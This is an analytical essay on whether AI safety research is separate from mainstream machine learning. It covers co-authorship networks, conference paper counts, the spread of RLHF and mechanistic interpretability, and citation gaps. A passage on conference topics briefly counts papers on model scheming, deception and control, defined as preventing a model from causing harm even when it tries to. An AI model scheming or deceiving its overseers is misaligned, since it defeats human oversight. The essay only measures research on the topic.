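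The other feature is how Thieser and LaViolette chose the papers. They started from landmark papers and added more by following X, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and by looking up prominent researchers on Google Scholar. They then checked the result against four reading lists: LessWrong's "Best Of" posts on AI safety, the materials recommended by Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley, Boaz Barak's syllabus for a Harvard course, and the references in a textbook by Dan Hendrycks. Papers found by looking up one researcher all share an author, so they automatically belong to the same component. Choosing papers by reputation has a similar effect, because famous papers often have famous authors in common. Including less well-known work by people outside these circles would add many of the small, disconnected groups that this network lacks.

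Several readers doubted the selection. Ryan Kidd co-directs MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers to safety research with experienced mentors. He thought 200 papers was a small number and pointed out that MATS alone had contributed to about 185. He named several similar programmes and research groups that keep lists of their papers, and guessed that adding them all would bring in 400 to 500 papers, many of them not in the original 200. Kidd has an interest in seeing MATS papers included, but the comparison does show that the corpus covers only a small part of the literature. Owain Evans, an alignment researcher, suggested trying a much larger corpus, with a looser definition of safety and a lower bar for quality, to see whether the results changed.

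Thieser and LaViolette agreed that this would be an important check and said they planned to do it eventually. They had considered selecting papers by a numerical rule from the start, but worried that keywords would distort the picture of such a fragmented field. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, which selected thousands of conference papers partly by keyword, suggests they were right to worry. But a hand-picked list isn't neutral either, and of their results, the giant component would probably change most with a broader list.

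### Authors with several affiliations

Thieser and LaViolette's main evidence about what connects the network concerns authors who have more than one affiliation across their papers in the corpus. They are fewer than 10% of all authors but over 60% of those above the 75th percentile of betweenness. Most of them moved between sectors in mid-career, rather than going from graduate school to a company or non-profit after their first papers.

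Taken literally, the percentages can't both be right. A quarter of the 1,815 authors is about 454 people, and 60% of those is about 272. But fewer than 10% of all the authors, or at most 181, have several affiliations.

Most authors probably have a betweenness of exactly zero. If an author wrote only one paper in the corpus, all their co-authors are linked to each other, so no shortest path needs to go through that author. If more than three-quarters of authors score zero, the 75th percentile is also zero, and "above the 75th percentile" means every author with a score above zero. For both percentages to hold, that group can have at most about 300 members.

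This makes the finding less impressive, because a person usually needs at least two papers in the corpus to qualify for either group. Someone with one paper can't have changed affiliation between papers and can't have a betweenness above zero. Suppose 290 authors have several papers and all score above zero, while the other 1,525 have one paper and score zero. If 180 of the 290 list more than one affiliation, then authors with several affiliations make up 9.9% of the network and 62% of those above the 75th percentile for betweenness. These shares match the published figures even if, among people with several papers, those who changed employers are no more central than those who didn't.

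Thieser and LaViolette add that the pattern holds at any threshold, but a higher threshold probably selects people with even more papers, who have had more chances to change jobs. The published figures don't separate the effect of moving from the effect of writing a lot, so a better test would compare movers and non-movers who have the same number of papers. The claim is still plausible, since someone who moves from a university to a company often keeps old co-authors and gains new ones.

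### Universities ahead of companies

Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind have the most papers in the network of institutions. But elite universities rank highest in eigenvector centrality, which gives an institution more credit for ties to well-connected partners, and the three companies rank much lower. Thieser and LaViolette conclude that the companies' research is more insular. Academics are also overrepresented at the top of the betweenness rankings for individual authors.

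This is probably true, since companies do publish a lot of work without outside co-authors. But eigenvector centrality is an indirect way to show it, because universities can also score well by appearing together on papers with many institutions. The share of each company's papers with an outside co-author would be simpler and more convincing, and anyone could calculate it from the published list. The reading lists may also have favored the universities, since two of the four come from Berkeley and Harvard.

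Kidd suggested another reason for the universities' lead. Fellowships such as MATS recruit mentors from universities and companies, and their fellows are often students. When a fellow lists their university as their affiliation on a paper, the university gets credit for work the fellowship organised.

The size of this effect depends on how the analyst codes the paper. In an invented example, three fellows who study at different universities write a paper with a mentor from a company. If the analyst codes the fellows by home institution, the paper produces six ties with a total weight of about 4.2. Three are between universities and three are between a university and the company, and the fellowship doesn't appear in the network. If the analyst assigns the fellows to the fellowship instead, the paper produces only one tie, between the non-profit fellowship and the company, with a weight of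 1.4. Both codings are defensible, and Kidd's 185 papers suggest that the choice could matter a great deal.

Fellowships may also affect the count of authors with several affiliations. A student who signs one paper as a MATS fellow and the next with their university looks like a researcher who moved between sectors, even if they never left graduate school. Thieser and LaViolette found that most authors with several affiliations were in mid-career, which limits this problem but doesn't rule it out. They accepted that fellowships might make universities look more central than they are. They promised to check how common such cases were and to look for a way to show which authors were fellows or mentors.

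### What has an assortativity of 0.087?

Thieser and LaViolette also report an assortativity of 0.087, close to the zero expected from random mixing. They don't name the attribute they measured, which matters because assortativity can be measured for any characteristic of the points in a network. *Two Decades of Network Science as seen through the co-authorship network*, for example, reports a high value of 0.57 for number of co-authors, which means that authors with many co-authors tend to work with each other.

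Here the attribute is most likely the type of institution, such as university, company or non-profit. The figure appears in the discussion of the institution network, next to a remark about "same-type clusters" joined by "cross-type ties". Thieser and LaViolette also take it as support for their idea that collaboration across institutions holds AI safety together. If they had measured the number of partners instead, the figure would be irrelevant to that idea.

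Even on the likely reading, companies could be very insular and the value could still be low. A network of institutions has no ties within an institution, so a paper by 40 Anthropic employees adds nothing to it. Suppose a company publishes ten papers with ten authors each. Eight are written entirely by its own staff, and the other two each have five authors from the company and five from a university. If nobody appears on more than one paper, the author network has 380 ties inside the company and 50 between the company and the university. The institutional network has only the link between the company and the university, so the company appears to collaborate entirely across sectors, although 88% of its authors' ties are to colleagues.

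This may explain why Thieser and LaViolette find distinct clusters of academic and company authors among individuals, but almost random mixing among institutions. Assortativity by sector in the author network would measure how strongly individuals are divided. It would probably be well above 0.087, though that is a guess, and unequal group sizes would distort it as they do any assortativity figure.

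### A trading zone?

Thieser and LaViolette describe AI safety as a "trading zone" instead of a unified field. Universities, companies and non-profits bring different resources, such as knowledge, money, computing power and legitimacy, and exchange them while staying independent. For example, a university group might gain access to a company's large model, while the company gains credibility from having academic co-authors.

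An announcement in Stanford PACS's *Technology, Culture, and Power Speaker Series* (2025) describes an earlier talk in which Eyal and Thieser used the same term after analysing 168 job advertisements from 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. Employers wanted people who combined academic rigour with an appetite for industry innovation, and independent thought with teamwork. Eyal and Thieser argued that such tensions are a lasting feature of AI safety rather than a sign that it is still immature. The network analysis therefore tests an interpretation they already held, and should be judged by whether it could have contradicted that interpretation.

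The co-authorship pattern probably can't distinguish the theory from other explanations. The researchers argue that dense clusters of one type joined by ties between types would be unexpected in a unified field, or in communities that are separate but overlap. But two separate communities with a few shared members would produce this pattern, with a cluster for each community and the shared members as bridges. An ordinary applied field might produce it too, since people in the same workplace write together and some change jobs. Co-authorship also records only one of the exchanges in the theory. It doesn't show who paid for the research or supplied the computing power, or whether a company influenced what its university partners chose to study.

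A comparison with another field would help show whether safety's position between sectors is special or typical. Thieser mentioned considering a different area of computer science, or a technology with strong industry ties such as blockchain mechanism design (the design of rules and incentives for blockchain systems). One reader had asked for the same maps of "capabilities research", the work that makes AI systems more powerful. Thieser thought this would make the analysis richer but would be less useful for answering that question.

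### Central among safety researchers

Despite these problems, the study is evidence against the view that the safety community does its important work outside universities. Academics were among the best-connected authors even though the papers came largely from sources the community trusts, including LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Better coding of fellowships could lower the universities' ranking, but it probably wouldn't remove them from the centre of the network.

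The network doesn't show whether those academics are close to mainstream machine learning. The study classifies authors by employer, so someone at Russell's centre in Berkeley counts as a university author even if all their collaborators are safety researchers. Like the conference network, this one omits papers on other subjects, so an author with many mainstream co-authors looks the same as one with none.

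The network doesn't show the attitudes of academic colleagues either. Naomi Saphra, who told Transformer that safety is now a popular topic in computer science departments, also compared academics' earlier distrust of alignment researchers to suspicion of "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". A professor could have faced that suspicion from an entire department and still be near the centre of this network if other safety researchers wrote papers with them. Pooling papers from 2015 to 2025 also hides any change in how many university researchers took part.

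Citations could add some of what the co-authorship network misses. A commenter, josh l, noted that the corpus reflects what a few well-known safety figures and institutions treat as canon, while "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", one of the 200 papers, has about 5,000 citing papers on Google Scholar. The network doesn't show how many of those citing papers come from mainstream researchers. Thieser replied that every purposive sample reflects the opinions of whoever selects it, and asked for suggestions to balance theirs. She explained that they had considered citations but chose co-authorship because it is easier to interpret and because they wanted to study collaboration, not influence.

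That choice makes sense for their question. But the problems they saw with citations, such as the difficulty of telling approval from criticism, matter less for a study of separation, because even a critical citation from an outsider would be a sign of contact.

One reader suggested a comparison with capabilities research, which could also help, but only if both sets of papers went into one network. Two separate networks could show that the fields have a similar structure without showing whether anyone has published in both.

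## Safety papers and topics in mainstream venues, 2015 to 2026

The co-authorship networks pool several years of papers, but yearly counts can show when safety topics reached mainstream journals and conferences. In existing counts, the number of safety papers starts to rise anywhere from 2015 to 2023, mostly because each count defines a safety paper differently.

### A rise from 2015 or 2016

Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety: state of the field through quantitative lens*, found that AI safety research increased significantly from 2015. They counted papers from 1985 to 2019 that matched their search terms for any of eleven areas, including explainability, adversarial robustness, fairness, privacy, AI policy and value alignment. They adjusted the terms in Scopus until about 90% of the results they sampled were relevant.

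Interpretability contributed more to the growth than any other area. A paper counted as interpretability research if "artificial intelligence" and either "interpretable" or "interpretability" appeared anywhere in its database record. Scopus records include the reference list, so the count could include an engineering paper that described fuzzy-logic rules as interpretable and cited an article from a journal with "artificial intelligence" in its title.

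The keywords suggest that this happened often. They include decision trees (1,017 papers), fuzzy systems (929) and genetic algorithms (738), and the journal with the most technical papers was *Expert Systems with Applications*. Value alignment and reward hacking, which are closer to the safety community's concerns, were among the small topics. Juric and colleagues knew they were missing such work, noting that much interesting research appeared only as preprints or on blogs and that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had decided not to publish most of its own research.

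*AI Safety for Everyone* dates the rise in safety papers from 2016. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh searched two databases for papers containing a term for AI or machine learning, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a term for a stage of a system's life, such as "design", "train" or "delete". The search closed on 1 November 2023 and found 2,666 papers. They added 117 more by following citations from 11 influential papers, including "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". The total is surprisingly small, since tens of thousands of machine learning abstracts probably contain both "robust" and "model". The description of the method doesn't explain what narrowed the results.

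Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh kept 383 papers after reading them. A paper had to focus on AI, include a clear need for safe AI algorithms in its motivation, and offer something useful beyond one narrow application. They applied the second condition generously. They sorted the papers into eight kinds of risk. The most common was noise and outliers, which covers problems such as training a classifier on wrongly labelled data. The least common was undesirable behaviour, which covers corrigibility, wireheading and existential risk.

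Their search was likely to make safety look like an extension of ordinary engineering, because the term "robust" is common in engineering papers. Both studies show that mainstream researchers published more on reliability and explanation from the mid-2010s onward, but they provide little evidence about the safety community, whose members wrote only a small part of this literature.

Neither study adjusts its counts for the growth of AI research as a whole, which was also rapid. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh assume that the spread of deep learning caused part of the rise, and Juric and colleagues list the growing number of publishing outlets among their study's limitations.

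### Ten conferences from 2020 to 2025

*Whose Safety?* avoids this problem by giving safety's share of accepted papers at the main conferences. For the paper, Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro had language models classify the titles and abstracts of papers from four machine learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI), three on language technology and three on AI ethics. They wanted to know whether safety research addresses harm to Black people, and found no safety paper whose abstract named a Black community.

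| Year | Accepted papers | Safety papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6,946 | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2021 and 2022 | 16,935 | 126 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 10,736 | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 14,513 | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 20,160 | 1,282 | 6.4% |

Safety overtook ethics in 2025, when ethics had 1,213 papers. More than half of the safety papers come from that year. Silva and Oduro also collected papers from 2026 but left them out because several conferences had not yet published their proceedings.

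A paper counts as safety if its main focus is aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control or catastrophe. Research on making narrower models reliable or explaining their decisions is classed separately. In a second pass, the model removed papers that only mentioned safety in passing, which cut the safety candidates from 3,172 to 2,182. A second language model often disagreed with these removals (kappa 0.46), but the growth follows the same pattern with or without them, so the strictness of this step doesn't explain the trend.

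Silva and Oduro's definition of safety explains much of the difference between their counts and older ones. They found 34 papers in all of 2020, while Juric and colleagues found at least 3,052 up to 2019, the number with the keyword "machine learning". Silva and Oduro also relabeled 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had classified as safety. Only 27.3% were safety under the new definition, while 31.0% were reliability and 32.1% were general machine learning.

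Part of the growth since 2020 may come from the definition too. Research on adversarial attacks counts as reliability if the target is a narrow image classifier, and as safety if it is a large language model. A researcher who attacked image classifiers in 2020 and chatbots in 2025 would enter the safety count without changing field, employer or co-authors. The rule makes sense, because a chatbot that obeys any request is easier to misuse, but it counts some of the general shift towards language models as growth in safety research.

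The mix of topics changed as this would predict. Work on attacking, defending and constraining models rose from 18% of safety papers in 2020 to 60% in 2025. Interpretability and related work fell from 56% to about a third, although the number of papers on it grew from 19 to roughly 417. Agent foundations, the theoretical study of how an ideal agent would reason, fell from 17.6% to 0.6%. Those percentages correspond to six papers in 2020 and about eight in 2025, so Silva and Oduro's statement that the topic almost disappeared is true only of its share.

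### Which safety topics reached the main conferences?

Silva and Oduro point out that 97.1% of the safety papers appeared at machine learning and language conferences, and only 63 (2.9%) at the three ethics conferences. Those three accept very few papers and published only 2.5% of all the papers in the study. Safety papers were therefore slightly more common there than elsewhere, so the low count does not suggest that safety researchers avoided the ethics conferences.

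Interpretability, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training make up 72% of the safety papers. Over six years, the ten conferences accepted 14 papers mainly about scheming and deception, 11 about evaluating dangerous capabilities, two about control (preventing a model from causing harm even if it is trying to) and one about biological risk. Those 28 are 1.3% of the safety papers.

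Safety non-profits such as Apollo Research and Redwood Research have concentrated on subjects including scheming, dangerous capabilities and control. The near absence of these subjects is some evidence that the safety community's most characteristic work still appeared elsewhere in 2025. The figure probably understates that work, because the model gave each paper one primary topic, so a study that looked inside a network for signs of deception might count as interpretability. Silva and Oduro also left out workshops and the separate datasets and benchmarks tracks, where papers on evaluation would be more common.

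### Workshops and dedicated conferences

Workshops, the smaller meetings held alongside conferences, were an early point of contact between AI safety and academic machine learning. Nate Soares, Eliezer Yudkowsky and two colleagues presented "Corrigibility", one of the safety community's best-known theoretical papers, at an AAAI workshop in 2015, so a count of main-track papers would not include it.

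A workshop can lead to a main-conference track on its subject. BlackboxNLP, a workshop for researchers who study the inner workings of language models, began in 2018 and quickly became one of the most popular in natural language processing (NLP), according to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024). Two years later ACL, the field's leading conference, added a track on the subject. New workshops can also serve researchers who don't feel they belong at an existing one. When researchers from the safety community took up the same subject, they preferred machine learning conferences and set up new workshops, including one at ICML in 2024. This brought them closer to machine learning but kept them apart from the language researchers at BlackboxNLP.

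Dedicated conferences are harder to interpret. SaTML, which started in 2023, is small, with only 130 papers in Roytburg and Miller's collection, whereas NeurIPS accepted 5,286 in 2025 alone. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) proceedings volume that includes Roytburg and Miller's paper has at least 663 pages, or about 47 papers if most are as long as theirs. Both conferences cover more than safety, so neither serves only the safety community.

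AI ethics has had its own conferences for longer than AI safety and may indicate what to expect. In the ten-conference study, the share of ethics papers at the dedicated conferences fell from 40% in 2020–22 to 32% in 2023–25, so having these conferences did not drive ethics research out of the mainstream. But almost half of the ethics papers at NeurIPS and ICML were about privacy, while the dedicated conferences had more on governance, participation and accountability, which machine learning conferences rarely publish.

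Safety research could divide in a similar way, with papers on jailbreaks and interpretability going to NeurIPS and papers on scheming going to specialist meetings. Safety's share of NeurIPS papers could then keep rising even if the two groups of authors had little contact. A dedicated conference could be a sign of acceptance or separation, and counting conferences doesn't show which. That depends on how many of its authors also publish at the large conferences and whether researchers there cite its papers.

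### RLHF becomes ordinary machine learning

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the clearest case of a safety topic that mainstream researchers adopted. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences", a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano, Jan Leike, Dario Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, described the modern version. In its experiments, people watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot or a video game and picked the better clip in each pair. A program learned to predict these choices, and its predictions became the reward that trained the agent. Christiano and Amodei had already worked together on "Concrete Problems in AI Safety".

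"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" appeared at NeurIPS in 2017, so mainstream researchers could read it from the start. OpenAI later applied its method to language models, including ChatGPT in 2022. By 2023 academics were redesigning the method. A Stanford group introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on people's choices without first building a separate reward model.

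A dataset posted on LessWrong in 2026 gives a rough idea of the later growth by counting preprints whose title or abstract contains certain phrases.

| Year | RLHF | Mechanistic interpretability | AI safety as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 25 | 69 | 351 |
| 2022 | 43 | 81 | 427 |
| 2023 | 275 | 125 | 890 |
| 2024 | 1,010 | 257 | 2,191 |
| 2025 | 1,777 | 657 | 3,813 |

The last column comes from a separate search that counts each paper once, so the other columns don't add up to it. The number of RLHF papers grew 71-fold in four years, compared with about 11-fold for AI safety as a whole.

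These keyword counts are only proxies for research on RLHF. The search terms include "RLHF", "DPO" and "preference optimization". The name DPO dates from 2023, so searching for it can't find the corresponding work from 2021. A search for "RLHF" would also miss the 2017 paper that established the method, because its abstract describes "human preferences" and doesn't use the later name. The search also finds papers that make RLHF training more efficient or apply it to translation, whose authors may have no interest in safety. The person who compiled the dataset warns that the shape of each curve is more reliable than the number of papers.

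Silva and Oduro found 398 papers on alignment training at the ten conferences in six years, while the keyword search found 3,130 RLHF preprints in five. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because conferences reject many preprints and other venues publish some of the rest. Still, a gap that large fits the idea that researchers no longer present many RLHF papers as safety research.

RLHF therefore shows that academic machine learning can adopt a method from the safety community within a few years, but this isn't evidence that the field also adopted the reasons for inventing it. Someone can fine-tune a model on human preferences to make a better product without ever having heard of the worry that a powerful system could pursue the wrong goal.

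### How a label can create a trend

The share of safety papers with a mainstream co-author can depend heavily on whether RLHF still counts as safety research. In a hypothetical example where only the RLHF totals are real, the core of the safety community publishes 500 papers a year, 100 of them with a mainstream co-author. Nobody in the core changes their habits, so the core's share is 20% in both 2021 and 2025.

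An analyst now adds the RLHF papers. In 2021 there are 25, of which 22 have a mainstream author. In 2025 there are 1,777, of which 1,600 do. The share for 2025 becomes

$$\frac{100 + 1{,}600}{500 + 1{,}777} = 75\%.$$

The analyst has added many papers by people who were in the mainstream all along. This makes safety research appear to have merged with the mainstream in the four years after 2021, when the figure was 23%.

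A stricter count might include only papers with authors from both communities. The 100 core papers already qualify. Suppose ten of the RLHF papers qualify in 2021 and 50 in 2025.

| What the analyst measures | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Core papers with a mainstream co-author | 100 of 500 (20%) | 100 of 500 (20%) |
| Core and RLHF papers with any mainstream author | 122 of 525 (23%) | 1,700 of 2,277 (75%) |
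| Core and RLHF papers with authors from both communities | 110 of 525 (21%) | 150 of 2,277 (7%) |

On the strict measure, the communities seem to be drifting apart, even though joint papers have risen from 110 to 150. Excluding RLHF altogether also has a drawback, because it omits the 40 extra collaborations, which are real contact between the groups.

Labelling people by their earlier work would also help. An analyst could identify safety authors from what they published up to 2020, then follow their co-authors on every subject until 2026. Newcomers would need a separate analysis, because many of today's safety researchers had published nothing by 2020. The analyst could then measure the spread of RLHF as a topic separately, and neither result would depend on when the analyst stopped classifying RLHF as safety research.

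### Mechanistic interpretability enters an occupied field

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal parts compute its answers. The same LessWrong dataset lists 34 preprints on it for 2020 and 657 for 2025. This growth looks like a smaller version of the rise of RLHF, but safety researchers developed RLHF before the mainstream took it over, whereas they moved into interpretability after language researchers had already been studying it for years.

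In *Mechanistic?*, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe trace the term "mechanistic interpretability" to Chris Olah, who introduced it in 2020 in a series of OpenAI blog posts about image-recognition networks. He wanted to distinguish his approach, then new in computer vision, from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a classification. Many researchers had come to distrust those maps. In 2021 Olah's group, by then at Anthropic, turned to language models.

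NLP researchers had been examining language models since at least 2016. They trained probes, simple classifiers that test whether a piece of information can be recovered from a model's internal activity. They also studied single neurons and attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier words. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that mechanistic work on language models continued this research in both methods and aims, and that the newcomers doing this work mainly brought a different culture. Many came from outside NLP, or from outside machine learning, because they thought understanding AI systems could reduce an existential risk.

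For two years the groups had few chances to meet. Until mid-2023 the newcomers shared most of their results on blogs, LessWrong, the Alignment Forum, Discord and Slack, or at invitation-only workshops. Some alignment researchers opposed publication because they feared it would speed up dangerous capabilities. Saphra and Wiegreffe think many NLP researchers didn't know about the new community, whose members may have taken the NLP researchers' silence on the forums as lack of interest.

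About 19 of the 34 safety papers that the ten-conference study counted in 2020 were on interpretability and related topics. The mechanistic interpretability community rarely published in academic venues then, so most of the 19 were probably by researchers with no connection to it. Silva and Oduro count interpretability as safety if it offers general insight into how models represent information or reason, which would include much of the older NLP work.

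### Missing citations

When the newcomers began submitting to conferences in 2023, NLP researchers complained that the newcomers ignored earlier work. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, welcomed a paper by Andy Zou, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues as important, but criticized it for not engaging with about five years of research on the same topics. Others wrote on social media that the newcomers were reinventing existing tools.

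Activation patching copies internal activity from one run of a model into another to see which parts change the output. Neel Nanda's influential 2022 guide to mechanistic interpretability credited the technique to ROME, a paper from that year on editing facts in language models, but Saphra and Wiegreffe trace its first use on neural networks to two papers from 2020. The guide also counted activation patching as mechanistic but not ROME, which is hard to defend on technical grounds. The computer scientist Jacob Andreas thought the label was "mainly a distinction of the authors' social network".

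The complaints are credible, but they don't show how often citations were missing. Saphra and Wiegreffe quote social media posts and examine popular guides, several of which begin their history of language model research in 2021 or 2022, but they don't count references in a sample of papers. People are also more likely to post about a paper that ignored their work than one that cited it properly. Saphra and Wiegreffe published their account in the 2024 proceedings of BlackboxNLP, the older community's own workshop. However, they consulted Olah and Nanda, and they credit the mechanistic community with making interpretability popular.

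Even if the omissions were common, they would be weak evidence that the safety community was cut off from machine learning in general, because mainstream machine learning also paid little attention to NLP. Saphra had earlier found that more than three times as many ICML 2020 papers cited CVPR, the leading computer vision conference, as cited any conference in the ACL family. A safety researcher who came from computer vision and didn't know the probing literature may have had much the same reading habits as other people at ICML.

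A citation study would therefore need a comparison group. It could count references to older NLP research in mechanistic papers on language models from 2021 to 2026 and in other ICML and NeurIPS papers on language models from the same period. If both groups cited that research equally rarely, the gap would be between machine learning as a whole and NLP. If the mechanistic papers cited it much less often, that would support the view that the safety community in particular had overlooked it.

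### Signs of contact since 2023

The separation has narrowed somewhat. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that meetings on mechanistic interpretability often feature established NLP researchers, and that mechanistic researchers have deliberately tried to publish at general machine learning conferences. Nanda conceded on a panel at BlackboxNLP that this effort had not reached specialist NLP venues by 2024. ACL's restrictions on preprints had deterred people, but ACL has since changed them.

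*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) brought together many of the people involved. Nine of the 29 authors list university affiliations, and the others include staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Nanda is an author, and so is David Bau of Northeastern University, who co-wrote the ROME paper that Nanda's guide had placed outside the field.

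In a co-authorship network, this paper would create 180 ties between the university authors and the other authors. But people can co-write a long list of open problems without ever working together on an experiment. The nine university authors also include at least one member of the safety community, Max Tegmark of MIT, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on existential risk. Later experimental papers co-written by Bau and people from the safety organizations would be better evidence of lasting collaboration.

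The venues may have begun to mix too. *Position* (2026), a critique of explainability research, identified 108 papers on interpretability or explainability among 1,978 accepted at ACL, and 79 among 2,871 at CVPR. A larger fraction of the ACL papers than of the CVPR papers were mechanistic, which could mean that the newcomers had started to submit to NLP conferences.

It could also mean that researchers already publishing at ACL changed their vocabulary. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe NLP researchers who adopted the word "mechanistic" because students, funders and audiences were interested in it. A researcher who published on probing in 2019 and on "mechanistic interpretability" in 2025 would add to the second count without any contact with the safety community.

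The term "mechanistic interpretability" has also become looser in meaning. Saphra and Wiegreffe found four uses, from a strict one that requires causal evidence to one that covers all interpretability research. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) uses a strict definition, under which a probe is mechanistic only if researchers use what it finds to intervene on the model. The search behind the 657 preprints includes probing papers whether or not they meet that condition. An earlier version of the search also included the word "interpretability" on its own, and removing it cut the count severalfold.

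Database counts make the field look much smaller. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports 3, 9 and 23 publications on "mechanistic interpretability" in Web of Science for 2022, 2023 and 2024, compared with 1,963 on "explainable artificial intelligence" in 2024. The preprint search found 257 on mechanistic interpretability in 2024, about eleven times as many as Web of Science. The narrower phrase explains some of the difference, and the database's coverage of preprints and conferences probably explains more. An analyst who relied on Web of Science would therefore underestimate how much work was done on the subject in 2024, when ICML held a workshop on it.

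## How separate other AI research communities are

Machine learning conferences neglect NLP research, which suggests that there are gaps within mainstream AI research too. A gap between AI safety and the mainstream would be remarkable only if it were wider than these, or wider than the general gap between university and company researchers. Recent studies measure both kinds of gap, but none singles out safety research.

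### Language, learning and vision

Muntakim, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Research Evolve?*, built a corpus called SciTraj from 32,559 papers published between 2015 and 2024. It contains 13,461 papers on language processing, 9,754 on computer vision and 9,344 on machine learning. They measured how often each community's papers link to its own and to the others' with an observed-to-expected ratio they call propensity:

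$$\text{propensity}(s \to t) = \frac{L_{st}}{L_s \times N_t/N},$$

where $L_{st}$ is the number of links from community $s$ to community $t$, $L_s$ is the number of all links from $s$, and $N_t/N$ is the share of the corpus that belongs to $t$. Machine learning papers make up 28.7% of the corpus, for example, so by chance they should receive 28.7% of the links from vision papers. In 2022–2024 they received about 24.7%, which gives a propensity of 0.86.

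The table shows all the values for 2022–2024. In each cell, the first number comes from SciTraj's own links and the second from ordinary citations.

| Links from | To language | To machine learning | To vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 2.07 / 1.99 | 0.41 / 0.56 | 0.10 / 0.06 |
| Machine learning | 0.19 / 0.38 | 2.71 / 2.26 | 0.48 / 0.65 |
| Vision | 0.07 / 0.11 | 0.86 / 1.12 | 2.41 / 2.12 |

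In the first set of numbers, each community links to itself 2.1 to 2.7 times as often as the baseline predicts, and links from any community to another are rarer than predicted. Of these, links from vision to machine learning come closest to the baseline.

Muntakim and colleagues inferred these links from the papers' text, although they call them citations. They extracted sentences that state a limitation, a future direction, a dispute or a causal claim, and used a language model to check each sentence against its context. They then connected the paper to others with similar content. Two further kinds of link, which make up 22% of the total, rely only on how similar two abstracts are and how many years separate them. One paper can therefore link to another without citing it. Three people checked the type of relation assigned to 300 links and judged 79.9% of the labels correct, but this doesn't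 show how many linked papers cite each other.

Links inferred from similar wording will mostly stay inside a field, because vision papers resemble other vision papers. The second set of numbers is better evidence because it is based on actual citations. Muntakim and colleagues took 21,633 papers with available reference lists and counted 138,049 citations to other papers in the corpus. Each community still cites itself about twice as often as expected. Citations between most pairs of communities are more common than the inferred links suggested, and vision papers cite machine learning papers slightly more than the baseline predicts, but language and vision papers still cite each other much less than expected.

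The machine learning papers all come from NeurIPS, so a vision researcher's citations to ICML and ICLR papers are not counted. Half of the papers with reference lists have four or fewer citations left after references to papers outside the dataset are dropped, so the numbers cover only a small part of what these researchers read.

### Which gaps are closing?

Muntakim and colleagues divided the decade into 2015–2018, 2019–2021 and 2022–2024. They say the pattern is consistent across all three but report values only for the last, so readers can't tell whether the gaps widened or narrowed. They also describe vision as joining in the second period, which makes the first a poor baseline.

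In *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) calculated observed-to-expected citation ratios for each five-year period between 2000 and 2024, using 106,622 papers from 13 conferences. The ratio for citations to machine learning rose from 0.8 to 1.3 in vision papers and from 0.6 to 1.1 in language papers. The ratio for vision papers citing other vision papers also rose, from 4.1 to 6.2, so a field can draw more on a neighbour while becoming more self-contained.

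Machine learning did not cite the other subfields heavily in return, and its ratio for citing any of them was at most 0.3 over the whole period. One-way citation therefore seems normal when one field supplies general methods to another. If safety papers often cited mainstream machine learning and received few citations in return, that alone wouldn't show that mainstream researchers treated safety differently from other specialisms.

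These ratios have a weak baseline, though. Li and colleagues calculate the expected number of citations from how many papers each subfield has, without adjusting for how many citations its papers typically give or receive. By this measure, papers at the general AI conferences AAAI and IJCAI went from citing each other twice as often as expected to only 0.4 times as often. This drop more plausibly reflects a large rise in citations per paper at other conferences than a decision by AAAI and IJCAI researchers to avoid one another. That rise could also account for some of the increase in citations to machine learning.

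### Universities and companies

Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, studied the boundary between academia and industry. They collected 127,065 preprints posted to the AI section of arXiv between 2021 and 2025 and had a language model classify each paper's authors as academic, industry, mixed or unknown. The model's labels matched a manual check on 93 of 100 papers.

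Their Normalized Collaboration Index (NCI) divides the actual share of mixed papers by the share expected if authors teamed up regardless of sector:

$$\text{NCI} = \frac{\text{observed share of mixed papers}}{\text{expected share of mixed papers}}.$$

The expected share depends on team size. If $p_A$ is the academic share of all authors and $p_I$ the industry share, a paper with $k$ randomly chosen authors is mixed with probability

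$$P(k) = 1 - p_A^k - p_I^k.$$

The two subtracted terms are the probability that all the authors come from universities and the probability that all come from companies. The published formula also allows for authors in neither sector, but its two shares always add up to one, so that part is zero. Maganur and Kejriwal's yearly averages imply that about 28% of authors are in industry. At that share, a randomly chosen pair would include both sectors 41% of the time, a team of five 81% and a team of ten 96%.

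Average team size rose from 4.4 authors in 2021 to 5.5 in 2025. This alone would raise the share of mixed papers expected under random mixing, so the actual share would have to grow to keep the index steady. The index was usually between 0.23 and 0.37 each month, so mixed papers were about a quarter to a third as common as random mixing predicts. It showed no clear trend in machine learning or language processing, but rose from a low level in human-computer interaction.

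Maganur and Kejriwal see this as evidence of an institutional divide and suggest that companies' greater computing power may be a cause. The size of the shortfall is weak evidence for either claim, because the baseline assumes that authors are drawn independently from the whole field, when teams mostly form within labs. A fairer baseline would shuffle the sector labels among institutions while keeping colleagues together.

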